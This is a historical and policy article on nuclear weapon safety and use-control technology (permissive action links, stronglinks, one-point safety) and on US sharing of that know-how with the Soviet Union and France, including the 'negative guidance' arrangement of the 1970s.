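# Nuclear laboratory cooperation and the sharing of safety technology between rivals

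## What nuclear safety and use-control technology does, and why a state might share it

Nuclear safety cooperation is the help one nuclear-armed state gives another in protecting its weapons, weapon materials and reactors from accident, theft and unauthorized use. The United States has been the main provider. Since the early 1960s it has described weapon locks to the Soviet Union, secretly advised French weapon designers, paid to secure plutonium and uranium in Russia, and helped make Soviet-designed reactors safer. At other times, notably with China and Pakistan, it withheld technology it had shared elsewhere. Explaining some of these devices reveals far more than explaining others, so understanding the cases requires some knowledge of what each device does.

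### The always/never requirement

Americans who work with nuclear weapons speak of an "always/never rule", under which a weapon must always work when the president orders its use and must never detonate otherwise. The phrase appears in *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of a public US Department of Defense handbook, where "surety" means keeping weapons safe, secure and under control.

The two halves of the rule conflict, because anything an engineer adds to stop a weapon from detonating may also stop it when it is meant to detonate. For example, the designers of the W47, a warhead for early submarine-launched missiles, ran a wire of boron and cadmium, which absorb neutrons, through the core so that no chain reaction could build up until a mechanism pulled the wire out. After some time in storage, the wire tended to break as it was pulled out, and for a while much of the American submarine fleet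 carried defective warheads.

For the "never" half, the Department of Defense sets three numerical limits on every American weapon:

- In normal conditions, before the signals that enable and arm the weapon arrive, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime.
- In an accident, such as an aircraft crash, a shipboard fire or a lightning strike, the chance must not exceed one in a million per accident.
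- If the weapon's high explosive goes off at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million.

A weapon that meets the last limit is "one-point safe". The high explosive is meant to squeeze the nuclear core evenly from all sides. A bullet or a hard knock would set off the explosive at one spot and squeeze the core unevenly. Designers have to match the core and explosive so that this produces almost no nuclear energy, and they can't add this property after the weapon is designed.

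Nuclear safety means measures that prevent an accidental nuclear detonation. Nuclear security means measures that prevent theft, sabotage or unauthorized use of weapons and materials, such as guards, alarms and staff vetting. Use control means devices and procedures that let people use a weapon only with proper authorization. The three overlap in practice, and the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires officials to consider how a decision about one affects the other two.

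The clearest difference between safety devices and weapon locks is that a lock has to withstand a person who can study its design, while a safety device has to withstand fire, lightning and clumsy handling. American designers have therefore published a good deal about the signals that operate safety switches and very little about how the locks work inside.

### Devices against accidents

In a modern American warhead, a barrier keeps stray electricity away from the parts essential to detonation. Power can pass through it only by way of two switches, called stronglinks. Each responds to a single pattern of long and short pulses, which engineers choose because nothing in nature is likely to produce it. Any other pattern locks the switch in its safe position. A person has to supply one of the patterns because the weapon does not store it. A sensor that tracks the weapon's flight supplies the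 other.

A warhead has two stronglink switches to meet the one-in-a-million limit for accidents. Tests and analysis give confidence that a single stronglink will fail to isolate the warhead in fewer than one accident in a thousand. If the two fail independently, the chance of both failing is below 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶. This holds only if no single flaw can defeat both switches, so they differ from each other and use different patterns.

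A hot enough fire will melt any barrier, so the circuit also contains weaklinks, which are parts that the weapon needs to work and that fail early. The usual example is a capacitor that melts at a fairly low temperature. Designers try to put it beside the stronglink so that the same fire reaches both and the capacitor fails first.

The flight sensor is an environmental sensing device, which blocks arming until the weapon has gone through the conditions of a real flight or drop. (The Department of Defense now calls it a trajectory sensing subsystem.) A missile warhead goes through hard acceleration, then free fall, then deceleration, and accelerometers can detect that sequence. A warhead in a burning truck doesn't go through it, and neither does one stolen without its missile, so the device provides use control as well as safety.

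Insensitive high explosive addresses a different danger, which is that ordinary high explosive can detonate in a fire or crash and scatter plutonium even if there is no nuclear yield. Explosives based on a compound called TATB are so hard to set off that the chance of accidental detonation is negligible. They are also heavier and bulkier, so American designers have left them out of some weapons. A state adopting them would have to design its warheads around them and would probably want to test the result.

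### Locks and procedures against unauthorized use

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock that blocks the arming of a nuclear weapon until someone enters the right code. The first ones came more from worry about allies than about rogue American officers. In 1960 a congressional party touring NATO bases found allied aircraft on runway alert with working American bombs on board, an allied pilot in the cockpit, and a lone eighteen-year-old American sentry with a carbine. When the visitors asked the sentry what he would do if the pilot took off without American permission, he said he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist in the party, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

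President Kennedy wondered whether such arrangements even obeyed American law, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, and he stopped sending more weapons to NATO allies until plans for PALs were under way. In June 1962, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), he ordered the locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether for American or for allied forces. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had set out four aims that such a lock might serve, in rising order of difficulty:

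- to stop a single psychotic individual
- to meet the legal and political requirements of American control
- to prevent unauthorized use by American or allied troops in a crisis or in battle
- to make a weapon useless to a group or a foreign power that had seized it

Wiesner thought that existing safeguards already met the first aim, at least in part. The last could not be met until engineers could build a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the lock. For immediate use, he could offer only an electromechanical lock that took a preset number and, for bombs that could not quickly be fitted with one, a mechanical combination lock over the socket for the arming plug. The program would cost about $23 million and finish in August 1964. He did not expect the locks themselves to make the weapons less reliable. But a locked weapon would not work without its number, so the "always"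 half of the rule now depended on a headquarters being able to get the number through.

Later locks did more. The public record of the categories is patchy, and Category C may only be a late version of Category B.

| Category | Code | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| A | Four digits | Electromechanical switch for missiles; crews plugged in a portable unit to enter the code |
| B | Four digits | For bombs; fewer wires, so that a pilot could unlock the weapon from the cockpit; later models limited the number of tries |
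| C | Six digits | Too many wrong codes disable the weapon |
| D | Six digits | Accepts several codes, for unlocking groups of weapons together, for training or for disabling; protection against bypass |
| F | Twelve digits | Apparently similar to Category D with a longer code; limited tries and protection against bypass |

Designers worried more that an intruder would wire around a weapon's lock, or PAL, than that he would pick it. In 1961 scientists at the Livermore laboratory set out to make a weapon that would become unusable if anyone tampered with its PAL, and by 1964 they had shown that the approach worked. Weapons with Category D and F PALs have this protection. After too many false codes or an attempted bypass, the weapon must go back to the factory. By the late 1980s specialists believed that even a thief with full drawings and the skills of a national laboratory could not detonate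 such a weapon without the code. If they were right, a rival who learns that the lock exists and roughly what it does gains no control over American weapons.

The United States invented permissive action links (PALs) but was slow to install them on its own weapons. In 1974, during a quarrel between two NATO members (presumably Greece and Turkey), the secretary of defense learned that many tactical weapons still had no PALs. In 1981, about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe had only mechanical locks. A rival that learns about a safety device may not install it promptly either.

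Some protections need no hardware. The two-person rule requires at least two vetted people to be present whenever anyone is with a nuclear weapon, each able to spot a wrong or unauthorized act by the other. The rule is common throughout the chain of command, as War on the Rocks, an online magazine on security policy, has pointed out, though several nuclear states still give one political leader the legal authority to order use. The magazine also distinguishes authentication codes, which prove that an order comes from someone entitled to give it, from enabling codes, which physically unlock a weapon and are the kind PALs need.

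### The weapons laboratories

Three American laboratories design and engineer these weapons. Los Alamos, in New Mexico, and Livermore, in California, design the nuclear explosive. Los Alamos built the first atomic bombs, and Livermore opened in 1952 as its competitor. Sandia, in Albuquerque, engineers most of the rest, including the arming and firing systems, the safety switches and the PALs. The Soviet Union set up a similar pair of design institutes in closed cities, the first in 1946 at Sarov (then Arzamas-16) and the second in 1955 at Snezhinsk (then Chelyabinsk-70). China's counterpart is the China Academy of Engineering Physics.

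The people in these institutes who understand why a weapon is safe often know how to design one or work near those who do. This makes them the obvious partners for safety cooperation, and it is also why security officials watch them.

### The case for helping a rival, and the objections

A nuclear explosion at a base or in a port could at first look like the start of an attack, and in a crisis the state's leaders might retaliate before they learned the cause. Every nuclear state's safety therefore depends partly on its rivals' switches and guards. Such accidents are plausible. In 1961 an American bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and on one of the bombs only a single safety mechanism still held. An unauthorized launch is worse, since the missile does as much damage as one that a government meant to fire, and a stolen warhead could end up anywhere.

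The superpowers acted on this logic, cooperating on nuclear safety and security even during the Cold War. In *Keep your enemies safer*, Ding (2024) attributes the uneven record of cooperation largely to tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pass on by working together and cannot fully write down. Officials and legislators who opposed sharing did so for four other reasons.

One objection to sharing is that it rewards proliferation. If a state builds a bomb against everyone else's wishes and then receives locks, vaults and visiting experts, the next candidate may conclude that a bomb brings assistance and a kind of recognition. This argument has little force for the Soviet Union, which had a large arsenal before any American proposed to help with it, but much more for a state that has only just tested a weapon.

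A state may also deploy its weapons in riskier ways once they are safer. Economists call it offsetting behavior when people take more risk because a safety device has made each risk smaller. A state without good locks can store its warheads in pieces or away from its missiles, but with good locks its generals can assemble the weapons and disperse them. American experience supports this concern. Kennedy's halt on new weapons for NATO ended once PALs were on the way, and American commanders, who had long resisted the locks, accepted them partly because locked weapons were easier to disperse in a crisis. Whether this is a reason not to share locks depends on what the recipient would do without them. If it would disperse its weapons in a crisis anyway, it is better for those weapons to be locked.

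Sharing safety technology can also leak design information, and how much it leaks depends heavily on the technology. The two-person rule reveals nothing about a warhead. The idea of a coded lock reveals very little, though its wiring and tamper protection would reveal a good deal about the weapon around it. Insensitive high explosive and one-point safety are part of the design of the nuclear explosive, so a useful discussion of them comes close to explaining how to build a better warhead. The recipient also takes a risk, because a rival's engineers who help fit a lock could learn how the weapon works or hide a means of disabling it.

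The remaining objection is that approving such help could lose a politician votes. The politician has to defend giving technology to an adversary's nuclear forces, and opponents have an easier case to make because it is hard to show voters that an accident was prevented.

### What the law forbids

Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, bars nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever". It also bars them from assisting, encouraging or inducing a non-nuclear-weapon state to make or otherwise acquire such weapons. The ban on assistance applies only to help for non-nuclear-weapon states. The treaty defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. India,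 Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and under this definition they count as non-nuclear-weapon states even though they have nuclear weapons.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty's drafters wanted to keep the number of nuclear states at five, and relaxing the ban on assistance once another state built a weapon would have defeated that purpose. The ban is therefore awkward for safety help, because an American can explain a warhead lock to a Russian without breaching it, but explaining the same lock to a Pakistani may be a breach if it helps Pakistan acquire better weapons. Lawyers can argue about whether a lock does that. Help with fences and guard training is much easier to defend under the ban.

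American law is stricter. The Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, treats as Restricted Data all information on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, and on the production of plutonium and enriched uranium for them, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it is classified without any official having to mark it. Passing it to a foreigner without authority can be a crime. A 1958 amendment lets the president share weapon design data with an ally that has already made substantial progress on its own weapons, a condition Congress wrote with Britain in mind.

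Because the Soviet Union was not an ally, American officials could tell it about a safety device only in general terms or after getting the information declassified. The Atomic Energy Act was in force when the Kennedy administration described its weapon locks to Soviet officials in 1962–63, though the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not yet exist.

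## Telling the Soviet Union about weapon locks

In December 1962, six months after President Kennedy ordered coded locks for the nuclear weapons in NATO commands, a senior Pentagon lawyer described the idea in a public speech in Ann Arbor, Michigan. The administration wanted the Soviet Union to hear about it. The two governments had not negotiated an exchange, and the Americans shared only the idea, without hardware or drawings. This was among the easiest ways for one nuclear power to help another, and it is still unclear how much difference it made.

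### The order of June 1962

Congress took up the locks before Kennedy did. In 1960 its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the weapons program, asked two consultants, Harold Agnew of Los Alamos and John Foster of Livermore, to look into them. After the tour of NATO bases late that year, a subcommittee recommended electronic devices to the president, according to a committee record published by the National Security Archive. The armed aircraft that alarmed the visitors were West German, the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported. Their nationality mattered to Moscow, which was especially anxious to keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands.

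Wiesner offered Kennedy five versions of a crash program, which differed in the weapons they covered.

| Option | Weapons to receive locks | Estimated completion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Warheads for Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy; bombs for allied aircraft on quick-reaction alert, four aircraft per squadron | June 1963 |
| 2 | All weapons for allied forces, except those for British delivery systems based in Britain | October 1963 |
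| 3 | All weapons for allied forces, including the British ones | December 1963 |
| 4 | Option 3, plus American weapons committed to NATO, except those on American delivery systems in Britain | March 1964 |
| 5 | Option 4, plus American weapons in Britain and those for carrier aircraft in European waters | August 1964 |

Kennedy chose the fifth option, although the third would have been enough to keep allies from firing American weapons. By including American troops, he treated the lock as a safeguard that any army might need, which made it easier to recommend to a rival.

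The program was hasty. Wiesner admitted in his memorandum to the White House that the equipment had shortcomings, and he had no specific hardware to propose for the Davy Crockett, a very small battlefield missile that might be deployed far forward. For other short-range weapons, he suggested keeping the arming plugs in safes that would destroy their contents. At the same time, Kennedy ordered urgent research on more advanced locks. In November 1963 he was still asking the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission for a summary of the procedures for using the devices, in a memorandum catalogued by The President and the Bomb (2018), an online collection of documents on presidential control of nuclear weapons. American officials were therefore telling the Soviet Union about the locks while they were still working out how to use them.

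### What the Americans disclosed and what they kept

Wiesner's memorandum and Kennedy's order carried the markings Secret and Restricted Data, so American officials told the Soviet Union only about the general idea.

Part of the idea was already public. The *Saturday Evening Post*, a popular American weekly, had touched on it in a 1961 article. John McNaughton, the general counsel of the Department of Defense, then gave the Ann Arbor speech to a conference on arms control. His speech carried more weight than the article because a Soviet analyst could take it as a statement of what the American government was doing. In 1963 the subject came up in person, first at a Pugwash conference, one of a series that brought together scientists from both blocs, and then at a meeting in Chicago.

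A listener could learn from this that a weapon can carry a lock that needs a code, and that a higher headquarters can hold the code until it wants the weapon used. He could also learn that the United States thought the arrangement good enough to install, which may have been the most useful part. Any general who hears of such a lock will ask whether it will make his weapons fail or slow them down in a war, and Wiesner had needed to answer both questions for Kennedy. He vouched for the weapons' reliability and pointed out that a headquarters could give the code to the American officer guarding a weapon whenever it wished, making the weapon as ready as an unlocked one. A rival who knew that the Americans were satisfied on both points could make a better case for locks to his own generals.

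The Americans did not share details of the wiring, the lock's position inside the weapon or the protections against tampering. Those details would have been more useful to a thief with a stolen American bomb than to a Soviet engineer, who had to fit a lock to a warhead of a different design and could do so without showing the warhead to anyone.

The concept was enough because the first locks were simple. Thomas Schelling, an economist and strategist close to McNaughton, remarked on their simplicity. An institute that had built a hydrogen bomb could easily build an electromechanical switch with a four-digit code. This fits Ding's argument that cooperation is easiest where little tacit knowledge has to be shared. The timing also helped. In 1962 Livermore was still working on tamper protection, and the Americans had few advanced methods to withhold. A similar speech about the locks of the 1980s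 would have left out far more of what made them work.

Another reason to tell Moscow about these locks was that they were fitted to weapons that West German, Italian and Turkish crews were trained to fire. A Soviet leader who believed the locks worked had less cause to fear that one of those crews would start a war, even if he never ordered locks for his own forces.

### The objection that safer weapons would go on alert

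Some American officials feared that if Soviet warheads had locks, Soviet leaders who distrusted their own officers might feel able to keep the missiles on full alert. More weapons on alert might mean more chances for something to go wrong, and a Soviet force that could fire at short notice would be a more dangerous opponent in a war.

The second worry had some basis in the balance of forces, since Soviet readiness could rise a long way and the United States had a lot to lose if it did. In 1961, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had only four intercontinental missiles, all on low alert at a test site called Plesetsk, according to The American Prospect (1994). The United States had 185 such missiles and more than 3,400 deliverable nuclear bombs.

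Simple arithmetic shows when the first worry would be justified. Suppose that each day on alert carries a risk *r* of unauthorized use, that the force spends *D* days a year on alert, and that a lock removes a fraction *e* of the daily risk. If the force responds by spending *k* times as many days on alert, the yearly risk goes from *rD* to about (1 − *e*) × *r* × *kD*. The lock lowers the total only if

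*k* < 1 / (1 − *e*).

A lock that cuts the daily risk by 80 percent therefore lowers the yearly risk only if days on alert rise less than fivefold. If the lock halves the daily risk, days on alert must rise less than twofold. The following illustrative figures, which are not estimates for any real force, assume a daily risk of 1 in 100,000 without a lock and an 80 percent cut with one.

| Lock | Days on alert per year | Yearly risk of unauthorized use |
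|---|---|---|
| No | 20 | 2.0 in 10,000 |
| Yes | 20 | 0.4 in 10,000 |
| Yes | 60 | 1.2 in 10,000 |
| Yes | 100 | 2.0 in 10,000 |
| Yes | 365 | 7.3 in 10,000 |

So the objection is strongest for a state that rarely puts its weapons on alert, which was roughly the Soviet position in 1961. It fails for a state that is already on alert much of the time. A force that spends more than 73 days a year on alert cannot multiply that by five, so an 80 percent lock will lower its risk whatever it does. (If the number of weapons on alert can also change, the thing to count is weapon-days.)

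The calculation so far overstates the lock's benefit because it leaves out launches that a leader orders by mistake, for instance after a false warning. A lock can't prevent these, since the leader supplies the code. Suppose that mistaken orders add another risk of 1 in 100,000 per day on alert. The total daily risk is then 2 in 100,000 without the lock and 1.2 in 100,000 with it. The force can therefore increase its days on alert only by a factor of about 1.7, from 20 to 33, before the overall risk exceeds what it was without the lock.

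The lock's net effect on safety, though, depends on how many of the extra days on alert it causes. Soviet missiles of the Plesetsk generation needed hours of preparation and fueling before launch, so distrust of officers was hardly the main reason they were kept off alert. By the end of the decade the Soviet Union had about a thousand intercontinental missiles, most of them in silos and of types that could stand ready for long periods. A government that spends that much on quick-firing missiles would probably keep many of them ready with or without locks. If so, most of the extra days on alert would have happened anyway, and the lock makes each of them less dangerous.

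The American experience with offsetting behavior in NATO is better evidence for the objectors, because locks did help make wider dispersal possible there. But political leaders had held those weapons back explicitly because the weapons lacked locks. The objectors needed to show that Soviet leaders were holding back for the same reason, and American officials knew little about how Soviet leaders controlled their weapons.

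### Whether the Soviet Union copied the idea

People who think the disclosures worked can cite a later article by General Vladimir Tolubko, who commanded the Strategic Rocket Forces, the Soviet service in charge of land-based missiles. They can also cite interview testimony that came through Stephen Meyer, an American specialist on the Soviet military.

Neither the Soviet commander's article nor the interview settles whether the idea for the safeguards came from abroad. The article can be good evidence that his forces had technical safeguards, but it would need much more detail to show where the idea came from. Commanders writing for publication also have reasons to make their safeguards sound reliable. An interview is more likely than an article on safeguards to reveal motives, but its value depends on how close the speaker was to the decision and how well he remembered it years later.

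Soviet leaders also had their own reasons to want locks. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, two months before McNaughton's speech, Soviet commanders on the island had tactical nuclear weapons without coded locks, and Moscow had to rely on orders to restrain them. After that experience, and having long used political officers and the security police to watch the army, Soviet leaders hardly needed an American to suggest a technical check on their officers.

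The simplicity Schelling noted makes it more likely that a description would be enough to reproduce the device, but also more likely that someone else would invent it anyway. Even if a Soviet designer took the idea from the United States, he may have found it in the *Saturday Evening Post*, a year before the administration tried to share it.

Better evidence would be a dated Soviet order for such devices, with a record of why Soviet leaders gave it. American officials in the 1960s had no way to get such an order. They had chosen a channel through which they asked for nothing in return, so the Soviets had no obligation to reply. In the mid-1990s, Western governments still had virtually no firsthand knowledge of Russian launch controls, according to the *Reason* magazine article "Dr. Strangelaunch".

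The disclosures probably made only a modest contribution. They may have helped Soviet officials who already wanted locks to win an argument with officers who feared that locks would fail in war. The disclosures had so few drawbacks that even this benefit would have justified them, provided that the locks did not themselves push Soviet forces onto alert.

### Proposals in the 1980s

The superpowers returned to the subject in 1971, when they signed an agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war. Each promised to maintain and improve its own arrangements against accidental and unauthorized use of its weapons, but the agreement did not set up any exchange of technology.

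In 1987 Dan Caldwell, an American political scientist, proposed wider sharing of PALs. Gerald Johnson, a physicist who had worked on nuclear weapons policy in the Pentagon under Kennedy, wanted the nuclear powers to hold regular exchanges on such matters. His plan would have addressed the main weakness of the 1962–63 disclosures, because people who meet repeatedly can ask questions and report what they have done. It would also have required much more of governments, which would have had to decide at every meeting what their experts could say. Neither proposal had led to a program of exchanges on locks by the time the Soviet Union began to break up.

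Washington and Moscow preferred to improve their communications, and in 1987 they agreed to set up nuclear risk reduction centers in the two capitals. The idea dated from a 1982 proposal by Senators Sam Nunn, John Warner and Henry Jackson for a joint crisis control center. Hermann, writing on crisis stability between the superpowers, called the result "a pale version" of what the senators had wanted. Although such a center can help one government explain an accident to the other, it cannot stop an officer from firing a weapon.

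The United States was also poorly placed to urge other countries to use locks, because its own navy still had none on its nuclear weapons in February 1990 (Los Angeles Times, 1990). By then, American and Soviet experts were complaining that the risk of an unauthorized American launch was growing. The remedies discussed in Washington were often weapons the Pentagon was already developing. In 1988, Nunn had suggested that the Pentagon consider shrinking the planned space-based missile defense to a system that could shoot down a few missiles fired by accident, and Pentagon officials promoted the B-2 bomber as a weapon a president could call back.

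### The August 1991 coup and Bush's offer

On 18 August 1991 the duty officers guarding Mikhail Gorbachev's "nuclear briefcase" at his holiday house in Crimea lost all contact with Moscow. Generals who apparently sided with the coup plotters had cut the lines, and according to The Moscow Times' *Whose Nuclear Button?*, Gorbachev could no longer order a nuclear strike. The coup collapsed within three days. The Los Angeles Times' *Bush Acted to Help Gorbachev Control A-Arms* reported that while it lasted, American officials were not sure whether Gorbachev, the plotters or the general staff controlled the weapons.

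A lock gives limited protection in a coup, because a general staff that holds the codes can use the weapons without the president. It gives more protection against Washington's next worry, that Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan might keep the Soviet weapons on their territory. If the codes stayed in Moscow, a republic that seized a weapon might not be able to fire it. Preventing a state from using a seized weapon was the last and hardest of Wiesner's four aims for a lock, since it required one that a state with engineers and plenty of time could not bypass. Koch (2018), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, suggests that the republics may have weighed even more with President George H. W. Bush and his advisers than the failures of control during the coup. Dick Cheney, the secretary of defense, thought the risk of an unauthorized launch "relatively small today" but was unsure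 about the arrangements two or three years ahead.

These fears weakened the old objection to helping. *Nuclear security in a transformed world*, an article written after the coup, described a deliberate Soviet attack on the United States or Europe as almost inconceivable, but listed accidental or unauthorized use among three main nuclear dangers. If war was that unlikely, there was less reason to worry about making Soviet forces readier and more reason to worry about poor control of them. Even conservatives with little sympathy for Moscow favored technical help. *Who Controls the Soviet Nuclear Arsenal?*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, urged Bush to send General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to Moscow at once to offer advice on protecting the weapons against accidental or unauthorized use.

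In his *Address to the Nation on Reducing United States and Soviet Nuclear Weapons* on 27 September 1991, Bush (1991) proposed talks on the safe storage, transport and destruction of warheads; the physical security and safety of weapons; and command and control arrangements that would better protect against unauthorized or accidental use. Kennedy's officials had described an idea and hoped the Soviets would take notice, whereas Bush asked for a discussion between governments in which Soviet experts would also have to talk about their own arrangements.

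In the same speech, Bush took American bombers off alert, withdrew most of the tactical weapons deployed abroad, and challenged the Soviet Union to make similar moves. These steps were a practical answer to officials who had feared in the 1960s that safety help would lead to more weapons on alert. If both sides improve their controls while cutting the number of weapons on alert, they reduce both the risk from each weapon and the number of weapons that pose it. However, Bush did not make the cuts and the safety help conditional on each other, and either side could have reversed its cuts.

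Gorbachev replied on 5 October, by Koch's dating, with cuts of his own and said he was willing to discuss warhead storage, transport and safety. The Soviet Union had dissolved by the end of December, and the talks passed to Russia. The United States soon funded work on the first of Bush's three subjects through the Cooperative Threat Reduction program. The second led to the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange of 1994. The third, command and control, produced much less that outsiders could see. It was the subject closest to the locks McNaughton had described in 1962, and discussing it required each side to explain how its leaders would order a nuclear strike.

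## Covert American help to the French weapons program

The United States gave France far more help than it gave the Soviet Union in 1962–63. American officials secretly advised French engineers on missiles from 1971 and on the safety of nuclear weapons from 1972. By 1973 the French were asking for help with the warheads themselves. France was an ally, so the case is poor evidence about whether rivals can trust each other. It matters because the two governments discussed a way to help weapon designers without giving them a design, which American and Russian scientists later used too. It also matters because a program that Nixon had limited to safety, computers and existing missiles grew to cover new missiles and the physics behind warheads.

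The public learned of this in 1989, when Richard Ullman, a political scientist at Princeton, published "The Covert French Connection" in the magazine *Foreign Policy*. He had interviewed more than 100 former officials and dated the start of the program to 1973. Declassified records support most of his account but indicate that it began in 1970–71 (Burr 2011, *The French Bomb, with Secret U.S. Help*).

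### From refusal to "minimal aid"

President Eisenhower was willing to share nuclear weapon technology with France, but the Atomic Energy Act prevented it. The Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975* attributes opposition in Washington partly to disputes with Paris over the Western alliance and a fear that a French force might start an arms race in Western Europe. In 1961 Kennedy also warned the British prime minister that aid to France would make the Germans much more likely to want nuclear weapons of their own. A 1964 White House order, *National Security Action Memorandum, NSAM 294, McGeorge Bundy to Secretary of State*, made the refusal formal policy. Two years later President de Gaulle took France out of NATO's military structure.

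Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, worried less about proliferation and thought that a better French force would strengthen the American position against the Soviet Union. In December 1969 the French Armaments Ministry asked the Pentagon for help with ballistic missiles. After meeting President Pompidou in February 1970, Nixon decided "to be forthcoming", according to the Wilson Center, and his officials then argued for a year about what that meant. Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, was willing to help make French missiles more reliable but balked at providing navigation equipment that might make them accurate enough to hit Soviet forces. Gerard Smith, who ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, asked Kissinger not to help at all.

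In March 1971 Nixon settled on what Kissinger called "minimal aid". One directive covered computers and the reliability of existing missiles, and another covered nuclear safety. Officials fought over the missiles and computers but hardly at all over safety. Kissinger told Nixon that the limited help would be a political gesture and would not commit the United States to a new policy toward other countries. American officials also expected to learn about the French arsenal from the safety talks, which they could not do by giving a speech like McNaughton's.

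### What the safety talks allowed

Before the talks could start, the administration had to win over Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, particularly its chairman, Senator John Pastore. Guidance issued in November 1971 barred American officials from sharing Restricted Data or Formerly Restricted Data, a separate class that includes information on weapons safety and storage. They could therefore explain the principles of permissive action links but not the details, although a memorandum the next month identified a loophole that might let them share some details.

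In 1971, official American policy on sharing nuclear weapon locks with France, an ally, was about the same as it had been for the Soviet Union nine years earlier. Unlike the Soviets, the French could meet American specialists and ask questions. American diplomats left the first talks, in June 1972, thinking that the French were already cautious about safety.

French leaders do not seem to have valued this help much. They wanted better missiles and lighter warheads. In March 1974 Major General John Wickham, an aide to the secretary of defense, wrote that they did not find the work on safety and warhead handling "particularly valuable", according to the State Department's *France, 1973–1976*.

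### How the program grew

The permitted help widened in three steps.

| Date | What the president allowed |
|---|---|
| March 1971 | Safety talks; help with the reliability of existing missiles; some computer exports |
| March 1973 | Information on simulating nuclear effects; protection of missiles and re-entry vehicles against those effects; intelligence on Soviet missile defenses |
| June 1975 | Help with a new generation of missiles, including several warheads on one missile; basic knowledge of how materials behave, related to weapon design; safety talks extended to underground testing |

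In 1975, *331. Memorandum From President Ford to Secretary of Defense Schlesinger* permitted help with missiles whose re-entry vehicles, the shells that carry warheads back through the atmosphere, all fall around a single target. It excluded Restricted Data and the means to send each warhead to a different target.

The French pushed hardest to expand the program. In July 1972 they gave John Foster, the Pentagon's research chief and by then the main American contact, a list that included next-generation missiles and smaller warheads. Foster apparently promised more than he was allowed to, and Laird had to restrain him. When Laird left office in early 1973, he told Nixon that the program had reached its limits and that the White House must decide whether to go further. Once American advisers had dealt with the permitted problems, they had to either take on harder ones or wind the program down,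 which would have offended the French government that the program was meant to please.

Both governments knew when they were going beyond their 1971 agreement. At a secret meeting in California on 31 August 1973, Jean Blancard, the French armaments chief, reminded Foster that the agreement ruled out help with the next generation of missiles, and said that France now wanted that help. Foster replied that they might have to revise the agreement.

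The weapons help did not grow out of the safety help, since the missile request came before the safety talks and Nixon approved both in the same month. A better example of safety cooperation moving toward weapons help came in 1975, when the State Department's *330. National Security Decision Memorandum 299* extended the safety talks to underground nuclear testing, partly to make French tests safer and partly to persuade France to stop testing in the atmosphere. Those were real benefits, since atmospheric tests spread fallout. But a state that tests underground can still develop warheads, and the instruments that measure a test are useful to weapons designers even if they were acquired for safety.

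### Negative guidance, step by step

The French minister of defense, Robert Galley, wanted advice on the trigger of a new warhead, and the Atomic Energy Act stood in the way. At the August 1973 meeting Kissinger offered a way around it, which the State Department's *313. Memorandum of Conversation* records almost word for word. Where the Americans could not give information, they could criticize French work, as in a seminar. This is negative guidance, and it has four steps:

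1. The French describe an approach, or several, that they have worked out themselves.
2. An American specialist compares it with what American designers have learned.
3. He says whether it is mistaken, without saying what would be right.
4. The French drop the mistaken approach and come back with another.

The two sides exchanged no drawings and discussed only French designs. Kissinger thought none of this needed congressional approval, and Galley agreed that choosing between two triggers did not require it.

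The argument's weakness is that the answers themselves carry information. If each answer is a reliable yes or no, *n* answers can distinguish up to 2ⁿ options. Three answers are enough to pick one approach out of eight, and ten can pick one out of 1,024, provided that the questioner can ask about groups ("is it one of these four?"). Asking about one approach at a time is slower. If exactly one of *N* approaches is right, finding it takes up to *N* − 1 answers, or seven for eight approaches.

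In September 1973 the French were choosing among only three warhead approaches, and help with that choice was at the top of their list, according to the record attached to *316. Memorandum From the President's Deputy Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)* (Scowcroft, 1973). If one of the three was right, an American adviser would reveal it by calling the other two wrong, even if he said nothing about the third. Kissinger also proposed to tell the French when an approach was merely complicated. With three possible verdicts, *n* answers can distinguish up to 3ⁿ options, so two answers could distinguish up to nine.

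An answer carries less information if the questioner could nearly have guessed it. When the French think an approach has a probability *p* of being right, a yes-or-no verdict carries on average

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

bits. That is one bit when *p* is 0.5 and about 0.47 when *p* is 0.9. But the number of bits is a bad guide to what an answer is worth, which depends on what the French would have to spend to find it out for themselves.

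In 1975 the Pentagon was holding samples of material for French re-entry vehicles and wanted to expose them to radiation in an American nuclear test of a kind that would probably not recur for four or five years. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt wrote in *333. Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff* that the French needed only "a simple confirmation" that the material was acceptable. They recommended running the test and telling the French nothing, not even that it had taken place. They also warned Kissinger that an enthusiastic Pentagon employee might pass on the result.

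Negative guidance has limits. It can only sort approaches the recipient has already thought of, so if the right one is not among them, he learns little more than that he should keep looking. He must also be able to build what he chooses. Unlike a beginner, France could gain a great deal from such guidance because it had already tested two triggers successfully. The recipient also has to reveal his own work, and Galley offered to show the Americans all of France's atomic data.

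### Whether it satisfied the law

An American who knows from secret work that an approach fails would seem to pass on Restricted Data by saying so, even briefly. Kissinger's distinction was about how the information was passed on, but the law defines Restricted Data by its subject matter.

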